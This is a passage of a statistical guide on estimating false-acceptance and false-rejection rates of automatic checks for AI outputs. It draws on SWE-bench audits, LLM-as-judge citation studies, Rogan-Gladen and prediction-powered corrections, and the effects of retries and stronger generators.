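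METR lists further limits of the 2026 study. It covers one agent set-up and part of one benchmark, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might remove many of the quality problems, so the gap doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. Maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All four passing patches in the 2025 study had that fault.

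### Reviewing the tasks instead of the outputs

Experts can also read a task's tests and judge whether they match the request. Like the affected-task share, the result counts tasks rather than outputs, and it depends on which tasks the experts review.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three experts independently examine each of 1,699 tasks, then keeping 500. Epoch AI later estimated that between 5% and 10% of those 500 were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks reviewed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

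OpenAI had chosen the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Choosing tasks this way helps find tests that reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the request left open, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the request. But the selection probably excludes many tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, because o3 would tend to pass those every time. The 59.4% therefore can't be read as a false-acceptance rate, or even as the share of tasks whose tests accept wrong patches.

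OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, did look for tests that check too little. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and referred disagreements for further review. The percentages are shares of all 731 tasks.

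| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 27.4% (200) | 34.1% (249) |
| Tasks whose main fault was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers found about 69 tasks with weak tests, more than twice the 30 found by the automatic analysis. They also assigned several faults to the same task more often, so the 9.4% may leave out tasks where weak tests were only a secondary problem. Each engineer formed an opinion from the request, the tests and the reference fix before reading the automatic analysis, but chose the final labels afterwards, so the analysis could have influenced those labels.

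Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. If 5% of those were broken, that would add 22 tasks and raise the engineers' figure from 34% to 37%. The figure for weak tests could rise by much more. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are better for finding unfair rejections than undeserved passes. If the filter caught only half of the tasks with weak tests, their true share would be nearly 19% instead of 9.4%. Rajan's search found wrong patches that pass on 23 of 100 tasks in the repaired benchmark, which also suggests that the review missed many tasks with weak tests.

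The engineers also saw no unflagged tasks as controls, so we can't tell from the audit how often they would call a sound task broken. Adding a random sample of unflagged tasks to the queue, without marking them, would address both problems, as long as the final estimate weights the two groups properly.

### Three tests for a cited answer

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not contain the words attributed to it, or does not support the claim.

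The first failure was common in an early tool that wrote references from memory. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* examined 162 references from a chat tool built on GPT-4 and confirmed that 60 (37%) existed. A check that looked only at formatting would have accepted all 162, including the 102 (63%) that nobody could find. The tool's users hadn't asked for references, and this rate doesn't carry over to systems that search for their sources first.

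A program can test the second condition by searching the source for the quoted words. Studies of whether sources support claims often omit this step. Some evaluators take passages directly from a fixed collection, so the passages necessarily match their sources. Others use excerpts supplied by the answering system. If nobody compares these with the original, an altered excerpt can mislead both the automatic judge and the expert.

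The third condition requires somebody to read the claim and the source together. Automatic checks usually give this job to a language model, whose instructions can weaken the test. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for AI research agents, requires the judge to count a reference as supporting a claim if only its title is available and the title suggests that the paper is relevant. *InsightRAG* (2026) includes citations that support only part of a claim in its published rate of "supported" citations.

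A citation may be inadequate even if the source fully supports the sentence. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should also consider the user's question, the rest of the answer and the other sources the system had retrieved. For example, the report of the blood-pressure trial in the first section supports the quoted sentence but doesn't answer the question about children.

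### Automatic support judges and human readers

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Both judged answers to 36 questions from 45 entries, deciding whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. For 22 of the questions, the assessors did not see the model's verdict. The table shows the distribution of the 6,742 pairs of verdicts. Five of its cells are published figures, and the other four follow from the published totals.

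| GPT-4o's verdict | Human: full | Human: partial | Human: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 8.9% | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| No support | 1.5% | 2.8% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human verdicts on 56% of the pairs, but that figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o accepted unsupported sentences. If we treat the human verdicts as correct, the table gives all three error rates. These rates depend on what the check accepts and what the user needs.

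| Check accepts | User needs | False-acceptance rate (a) | Wrong share of accepted (w) | False-rejection rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | Full support | 27% | 34% | 26% |
| Full or partial | Full or partial | 61% | 26% | 7% |
| Full or partial | Full support | 72% | 52% | 4% |

The last row applies when a reader takes "supported" to mean that the source backs the whole sentence, but the check also accepts partial support. More than half of the accepted sentences would then not be supported in the reader's sense.

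For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and the false-acceptance rate in the first row fell to about 21%. The different questions may explain part of the change, but assessors may also be reluctant to overrule a verdict they have seen. A team that validates its check this way can get better figures without improving the check.

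The human verdicts were not reliable enough to treat as the truth either. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Where the original assessors had not seen GPT-4o's verdict, this judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and with the assessor on 31%. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. The rates in the table above are therefore probably too high, but one additional judge is not enough to show by how much. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more often, but this is weaker evidence because language models may make the same mistakes.

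A smaller study found the same leniency in a different model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers assessed whether the cited excerpts fully supported each of 80 claims from AI-written research reports. The automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 claims, the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers had not. At least 28% of the claims that the judge accepted were therefore not fully supported in the researchers' view.

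Some of this disagreement came from the way the claims were written. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without Elicit's claims. In an earlier round, the experts picked their own claims from each report, so they and the automatic judge often assessed different sentences. Giving both the same claims removed that source of disagreement.

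Agreement may also depend on how well the reviewers know the topic. Hwang and colleagues had experts and an automatic judge each decide which of two reports had better-supported claims. They agreed on 63% of the pairs when the questions were near the experts' own field, and on 53% when the experts had written the questions themselves, about topics they knew intimately. Only four or five experts took part, so the difference may be due to chance. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know a literature well expect more from a citation. If so, a check validated against general readers could look worse to specialists.

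## Turning audit counts into a rate with an interval

Suppose a check accepts 360 of a solver's 500 outputs and rejects the other 140. Reviewers examine a random 200 of the accepted outputs and find 30 wrong. They examine a random 70 of the rejected outputs and find 7 correct. If the reviewers are right, these counts are enough to estimate every rate defined at the start.

1. The pass rate, p, is 360/500 = 72%.
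2. The wrong share of accepted outputs, w, is 30/200 = 15%. If the same share applies to all 360, then 54 are wrong and 306 are correct.
3. Of the rejected outputs, 7/70 = 10% are correct. Applied to all 140, that makes 14 correct and 126 wrong.
4. Adding the two groups gives 320 correct outputs and 180 wrong ones, so the true success rate, t, is 320/500 = 64%.
5. The check accepted 54 of the 180 wrong outputs, so the false-acceptance rate, a, is 30%. It rejected 14 of the 320 correct ones, so the false-rejection rate, r, is 4.4%.

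| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 306 | 14 | 320 |
| **Wrong** | 54 | 126 | 180 |
| **Total** | 360 | 140 | 500 |

### An interval for the wrong share

A different random sample of 200 outputs would probably have contained a different number of wrong ones, such as 26 or 35 instead of 30. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. Over many audits, the procedure used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time.

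The simplest version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 15% ± 4.9 points. That works badly when errors are few. With 1 error in 20 outputs, for instance, it runs from −5% to 15%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values by asking which true rates would make the observed count unsurprising. For an observed share x in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

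For 30 errors in 200, the interval is 10.7% to 20.6%. For 1 in 20, it is 0.9% to 23.6%.

The interval of 10.7% to 20.6% applies to the solver's accepted outputs in general. For these 360 alone, it narrows to about 12% to 19%, because the team has already examined more than half of them.

The team should decide before it starts how many outputs to review. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that an ordinary interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A team that keeps reviewing until the result looks good will get an interval that is too optimistic.

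### Why reviewing accepted outputs isn't enough

If the reviewers had looked only at accepted outputs, they would still have found that w is 15%. But they couldn't have calculated a, because its denominator includes the wrong outputs that the check rejected. The table shows how much a depends on those unseen outputs.

| Share of the 140 rejected outputs that are wrong | False-acceptance rate a |
|---|---|
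| 100% | 54/194 = 28% |
| 90% | 54/180 = 30% |
| 50% | 54/124 = 44% |
| 0% | 54/54 = 100% |

Reviewing a few rejected outputs helps only if the team accounts for having reviewed different shares of the accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose reviewers examine 200 accepted outputs, more than half of all those accepted, and find 30 wrong. They also examine 10 rejected outputs, one in 14 of those rejected, and find 9 wrong. Dividing 30 by the 39 wrong outputs found gives an acceptance rate of 77%, which is too high because the count leaves out most of the wrong outputs that the check rejected.

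Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. To correct for it, Begg and Greenes proposed scaling each group up to its full size before calculating the rates, as in steps 2 to 5. With 9 of 10 rejected outputs wrong, this correction gives 30% again.

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show how large the bias can be. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 later had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Those 471 included 30% of the patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one. Among them, the scan had correctly cleared 14% of the healthy patients, compared with 59% after the correction. The share of positive scans that were right stayed at 46%, just as w stays at 15% in the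 example.

The same tutorial gives a formula for the interval. In the example, the margin for a is

1.96 × a(1 − a) × √(500/(360 × 140) + 170/(30 × 200) + 7/(63 × 70))

which is 8.2 points, so a lies between about 22% and 38%. The three terms under the root come from the pass rate, the accepted sample and the rejected sample. The accepted sample contributes 71% of the total, so reviewing more accepted outputs is the best way to narrow this interval. For r, the interval is about 1.3% to 7.4%, and over 90% of the uncertainty comes from having found only seven correct outputs among the rejected ones.

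The correction assumes that, within each group, the choice of what to review did not depend on whether the output was wrong. If reviewers picked accepted outputs that looked odd, even w is biased. When Arifin and Yusof used a method that allows the choice to depend on the disease itself, the estimated share of positive scans that were correct rose from 46% to 66%.

### Working back from a pass rate

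Once a team has measured a and r, it can estimate the success rate of a new batch without reviewing it. The method is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the rearranged formula for the pass rate in the first section:

p = a + (1 − a − r)t

Solving for t gives

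t = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

With the example's figures, t = (0.72 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.044) = 64%. This matches the result in step 4, which confirms the algebra but not the accuracy of the audit, because a and r came from the same counts.

The formula is more useful for outputs that nobody has reviewed. If the check accepts 60% of the next 1,000 outputs, the estimated success rate is 0.30/0.656, or about 46%. The wrong share of accepted outputs is then a(1 − t)/p, or 27%, nearly twice the earlier share. This assumes that the check makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates as before.

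The interval has to include the uncertainty in a and r as well as in the pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an approximation in which the variance of t is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × var(a) + t² × var(r)] / (1 − a − r)²

For the new batch, this gives a margin of about 8.5 points, so t is between 37% and 54%. Treating a and r as exact would understate the margin as 4.6 points. In simulations with a = 30% and r = 10%, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained it, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

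### When the correction breaks down

Dividing by 1 − a − r magnifies every error in the pass rate, and the effect grows as a + r approaches 1.

| a | r | 1 − a − r | Change in t from a 2-point error in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4% | 0.656 | 3 points |
| 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 7 points |
| 60% | 30% | 0.10 | 20 points |
| 65% | 33% | 0.02 | 100 points |

When a + r equals 1, the check accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so the pass rate does not depend on the success rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula then fails because its denominator is zero.

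The formula can also give impossible success rates. If the check accepted only 25% of a batch, the formula would give a success rate of −8% with the example's figures. A check that accepts 30% of wrong outputs should accept at least 30% of any large batch, so either a is too high for this batch or the pass rate is low by chance. A pass rate above 1 − r gives a success rate above 100%.

A corrected rate can fall below zero when an error rate used in the correction is based on too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an automatic judge of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. It reports that three of the four corrected rates for the film catalogue MovieLens were negative, because one of the judge's error rates came from only three labelled items. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

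Some researchers replace negative values with zero. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs labelled as making different points, or 3.2%. It matched 6.0% of 19,901 pairs of criticisms from different human reviewers. The correction reduced this to 3.4%, with an interval from 0% to 7.7%. Running the model on more reviewer pairs would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the model's error rate from 3 mistakes in 94 labelled pairs.

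The opposite case is a check that never rejects anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to stop bad conversations flagged none of 100, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

With a pass rate of 100%, the formula becomes t = (1 − a)/(1 − a − r). For any check that does better than chance, t is then at least 100%, so the corrected number of defects is zero or negative. If a is also 100%, as it would be for a gate that can't detect these defects, the formula is zero divided by zero. No correction can recover the number of defects from the gate's verdicts, because the verdicts would have been the same with 23 defects or none.

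The system's language model had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never used the notes. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. People still had to review conversations to estimate the defect rate, but the notes could be a starting point for repairing the gate.

### When reviewers find no errors

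If reviewers examine 300 accepted outputs and find none wrong, the best single estimate of w is zero, but w could easily be 0.5%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n for a sample of n outputs with no errors, so w is probably below 1% here.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no errors in n independent outputs, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the true rate is q. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3% for 300 outputs, because it leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%.

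Lower limits need larger samples. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no errors. The limit also applies only to the kind of output in the sample. Finding no errors in 300 accepted outputs puts a limit on w, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A limit on a, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, requires a sample of outputs known to be wrong, such as 300 that the check rejected every time.

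The gate in the ordering system caught none of the 23 defects, so the rule of three puts its detection rate below 13%. It also flagged none of the 100 conversations, so the same rule puts the share it would flag below about 3%. This second limit is not an estimate of how often conversations contain defects.

### Reviewing suspicious outputs more often

Random samples can waste reviewers' time on outputs that are obviously fine. Suppose a second model marks 60 of the 360 accepted outputs as suspicious. Reviewers examine all 60 and find 30 wrong. They also examine a random 100 of the other 300 and find 8 wrong.

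Dividing 38 errors by 160 reviews gives 24%, which is too high because the sample contains too many suspicious outputs. The solution is to weight each reviewed output by one divided by its chance of review. Each suspicious output counts once, and each of the others counts three times:

w = (30 × 1 + 8 × 3) / 360 = 54/360 = 15%

For these 360 outputs, the margin is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.1 points for 160 reviews chosen entirely at random. The reduction is small here but grows as the second model gets better at picking out errors.

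*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a family of methods that select outputs for human review based on a model's uncertainty, then correct the resulting bias with the same kind of weights. They all require every output to have a known chance of review. If reviewers skip a group of outputs, no weight can correct for the omission. Very small chances are also a problem because one error in an output with a 1% chance of review counts as 100 errors and can dominate the estimate.

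### Errors that cluster on tasks

The intervals so far assume that the reviewed outputs are independent, which they often aren't. If a test suite misses a boundary case, several attempts at that task may pass with the same mistake.

Suppose the 200 reviewed outputs in the example come from 40 tasks, with five attempts at each. In the extreme case, all five attempts at a task are right or all five are wrong. The audit then contains 40 independent results, and the Wilson interval for w widens from 10.7–20.6% to about 7–29%. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is ρ, the effective number of outputs is 200/(1 + 4ρ). When ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 67 and the interval is roughly 8–25%.

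The usual way to allow for clustering is to resample whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap.

1. Draw as many tasks as the audit covered, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every output and review belonging to each task drawn.
3. Recalculate w, a, r and t from these outputs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

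Kim and colleagues did this 10,000 times, using 82 scientific papers instead of tasks. Each time, they also redrew the judge's two error rates to reflect the uncertainty in its labels.

Resampling can't help when an audit finds no errors, because every resample will have none either. The rule of three still applies, but the cautious choice for n is the number of tasks rather than outputs. If 300 clean outputs come from 30 tasks, the upper limit could be as high as 10%.

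### Errors made by the reviewers

All of these calculations treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. If reviewers recognise a share s of the wrong outputs and mistakenly condemn a share f of the correct ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction works on their verdicts too. The true wrong share in any group is

(share judged wrong − f) / (s − f)

Applying this separately to the accepted and rejected outputs in the example gives the following.

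| Wrong outputs recognised (s) | Correct outputs condemned (f) | w | a | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% |
| 95% | 2% | 14.0% | 27.5% | 2.4% | 63.4% |
| 90% | 0% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 5% | 11.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 63.5% |

In the last row, the success rate barely changes, but *a* falls by nearly seven points and the false rejections fall to zero. Reviewers who miss 10% of wrong outputs would call about seven of 70 wrong outputs correct. The reviewers called seven of the rejected outputs correct, so the check may never have rejected a correct output.

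If the reviewers recognised only 80% of wrong outputs and never marked a correct one as wrong, the formula would give 112% as the share of rejected outputs that were wrong, an impossible figure. Reviewers that poor are therefore unlikely to have produced these counts.

A single pair of reviewer error rates may not fit every group. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machinery, corrected its reviewers' verdicts separately for each group of recordings. It assumed false-alarm rates of 5% to 10% on normal recordings in easy groups and 15% to 30% in a group with many hard cases. On a blind test of the hardest cases, the rate was 58%. In a software audit, the wrong outputs that a check accepts are likely to be harder to recognise than those it rejects, so reviewers may miss more of them.

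High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out such errors. Kim and colleagues had two experts judge whether each of 908 criticisms was correct, and they agreed on 85.8%. But the experts considered most criticisms correct, and the published agreement statistic implies that they would have agreed on about 80% by chance alone. In the ordering-agent study by Zhang and colleagues, two people labelled the same 80 conversations and agreed on 90%. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect.

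### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen method estimates a and r separately, then uses them to calculate t. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the check's pass rate is from the true rate on a random labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the check's overall pass rate.

Suppose the check accepts 72% of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers label another 250, chosen at random from the same source, and find that the check wrongly accepted 27 and wrongly rejected 7. The pass rate in the sample is therefore too high by (27 − 7)/250, or 8 points, and the PPI estimate is 72% − 8% = 64%.

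A refinement called PPI++ gives the check's verdicts less weight when the check is poor. All of these methods estimate 64% from the same data, but with different margins. The margins in the table follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 250 human labels alone | ± 6.0 points |
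| Rogan-Gladen | ± 6.2 points |
| PPI | ± 4.5 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.3 points |

Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse here than ignoring the check and the 10,000 outputs and using only the 250 labels. It uses the labels only to estimate the check's error rates and ignores the fact that 160 of the 250 outputs were correct. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two model answers. None of the seven language-model judges they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

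According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels that PPI saves is roughly the share of the variation in correctness that the check explains. In the example, the check explains 49%, so 250 labels with PPI++ give about the same precision as 480 labels alone. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 labels.

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples drawn from one source, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the check is perfect. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, so the Rogan-Gladen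 intervals gave almost no information about the rate.

Rogan-Gladen is more accurate than PPI when the labelled outputs come from a batch with a different success rate from the one being measured. Suppose a weaker solver is right only 30% of the time and the check's error rates stay the same. The check will accept about 50% of its outputs. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 30%, but PPI gives 42% if it subtracts the 8 points estimated from the old labels. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this bias in simulations. PPI therefore needs fresh labels from each solver, while Rogan-Gladen can in principle reuse old ones.

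### One set of labels for several models

A team comparing many models may want to reuse labels, but this works only if the check has the same error rates for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the rates differ. Any difference between two models biases the comparison, and dividing by 1 − a − r magnifies that bias. In one set of simulations, a large enough difference made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

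Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with 1 − a − r equal to 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
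| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the labels increased the error in an already wrong answer, and the true value fell well outside the interval. Using separate labels removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct winner but overestimated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value.

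Correcting each experimental condition separately can still leave it unclear whether the conditions differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions this way, which reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval that includes zero (−14.6 to +19.7).

Fiedler recommends calculating 1 − a − r for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing any labels. A clear difference rules out sharing, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

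## When a measured rate stops applying

A false-acceptance rate describes how a check treats one particular collection of wrong outputs, so the rate can change when those outputs change, even if nobody has edited the check. In the search for wrong SWE-bench patches, a newer model produced wrong patches that passed the same tests on far more tasks than an older model did. Ordinary use can have a similar effect, such as when a team lets its solver retry, replaces the solver with a better one, or trains a model on the check's verdicts.

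### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a solver gets 1,000 easy tasks, where each attempt is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 hard tasks, where each attempt is right 5% of the time. The check accepts 10% of wrong outputs on both kinds of task and never rejects a correct one (a = 10%, r = 0).

With one attempt per task, the check accepts 900 correct and 10 wrong outputs on the easy tasks, and 50 correct and 95 wrong ones on the hard tasks. That makes 105 wrong outputs among 1,055 accepted, so w is about 10%.

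If the solver instead retries until an output passes, every task ends with one accepted output. On the easy tasks, 1.1% of these are wrong (10 in every 910). On the hard tasks, 66% are wrong (95 in every 145). Each group now contributes 1,000 accepted outputs, so w is the average of the two shares, about 33%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted output | Tasks with a correct accepted output | Wrong share of accepted outputs (w) |
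|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 63% | 54% | 15% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 98% | 66% | 33% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 33% |

The check still accepts 10% of wrong attempts. But 855 of the hard tasks had no accepted output after a single attempt, and retrying gives each of them one that is probably wrong. Going from 5 attempts to 20 adds 21 percentage points to the share of tasks that pass but only 7 to the share solved correctly.

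Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this effect. If a single attempt at a task has pass rate p and wrong share w, the chance of ending with a correct accepted output after N attempts is

(1 − w) × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling on the success rate. In the example, the ceiling is 99% for easy tasks and 34% for hard ones. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the solver submits either the first accepted output or a random one. Iyengar also proved that false acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N × a, compared with a check that never accepts a wrong output. If a is 0.1%, the reduction over ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

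The argument about retrying comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the check, then used much larger test suites to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the tasks that remained. The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

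They then gave one point for each accepted program that was correct and subtracted a penalty for each one that was wrong. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if nothing was subtracted for the attempts themselves. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. In the example above, a penalty of one point would make two attempts the best limit.

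No number of retries can make up for a weaker model if its accepted outputs are right less often than a stronger model's first attempts. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

The measured shares of wrong programs may be too high, because Stroebl and colleagues counted every program that failed the larger tests as wrong, and in Zhang's MBPP study only about half of such failures were real errors. An overestimate would change the size of the effect, but the ceiling still exists whenever *a* is above zero.

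Iyengar has since measured false acceptance across models on larger versions of HumanEval and MBPP and on CodeContests, and found that checks accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong outputs. Iyengar presents this as a replication, yet Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false acceptances. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measures a, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, while Stroebl and colleagues compare w, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For a check that accepts every correct output, w is about 5% if a strong model is right 80% of the time and the check accepts 20% of its errors, but about 29% if a weak model is right 20% of the time and the check accepts 10% of its errors.

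### Repeating the check

Some teams rerun the check instead of the solver. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against pipelines that rerun an unreliable check until it passes and keep no record of the failures. More outputs then pass by accident. If an unstable test accepts a given wrong output 5% of the time, allowing up to three runs raises the chance of acceptance to 14%.

Asking a language-model judge several times and taking the majority verdict can also raise w, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. For 40% of the wrong answers, it accepts each one 70% of the time, and it never accepts the rest. With one call, it accepts 90% of correct answers and 28% of wrong ones. With very many calls, the majority accepts all of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, w rises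 from 24% to 29%.

Iyengar proved that, in general, for a single task with many attempts, extra calls raise w when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but not on the science benchmark GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so another judge often made the same mistake.

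If a check gives a score, a team can instead raise the score needed to pass. This lowers a but raises r, though retrying can make up for the extra false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy attainable this way depends on how the check behaves at its strictest settings, which a team can't predict from measurements with only a few attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that this accuracy also depends on how well the generator's attempts cover the good answers.

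### A stronger generator

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the rate *a* depends on the generator. The study used 15 language models, each both to generate answers and to judge them. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The tasks included 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, along with sets of knowledge and reasoning questions.

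Each generator model answered every problem 64 times. The team then picked eight of each generator's answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. Each judge received the problem and one answer, without an answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To compare generators fairly, the team calculated how often judges rejected wrong answers only on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once.

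On the mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas, as did a larger judge the team tested later.

Suppose a team measures *a*, the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, on the weaker generator and gets 32%. The team then switches to the stronger generator, which is right 80% of the time. Assuming the check never rejects a right answer, the team would expect 7% of the accepted answers to be wrong. But *a* is 83% on the stronger generator, so 17% of them will be wrong.

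Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Problem difficulty mattered more for false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

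Filtering can help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering. After GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

These judges had no answer key and ran no code, so the size of the effect may not carry over to test suites. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that the effect extends to checks with a reference answer. But Iyengar's results on code point in the same direction, as does Zhang's exploratory experiment with programs that had passed the MBPP tests.

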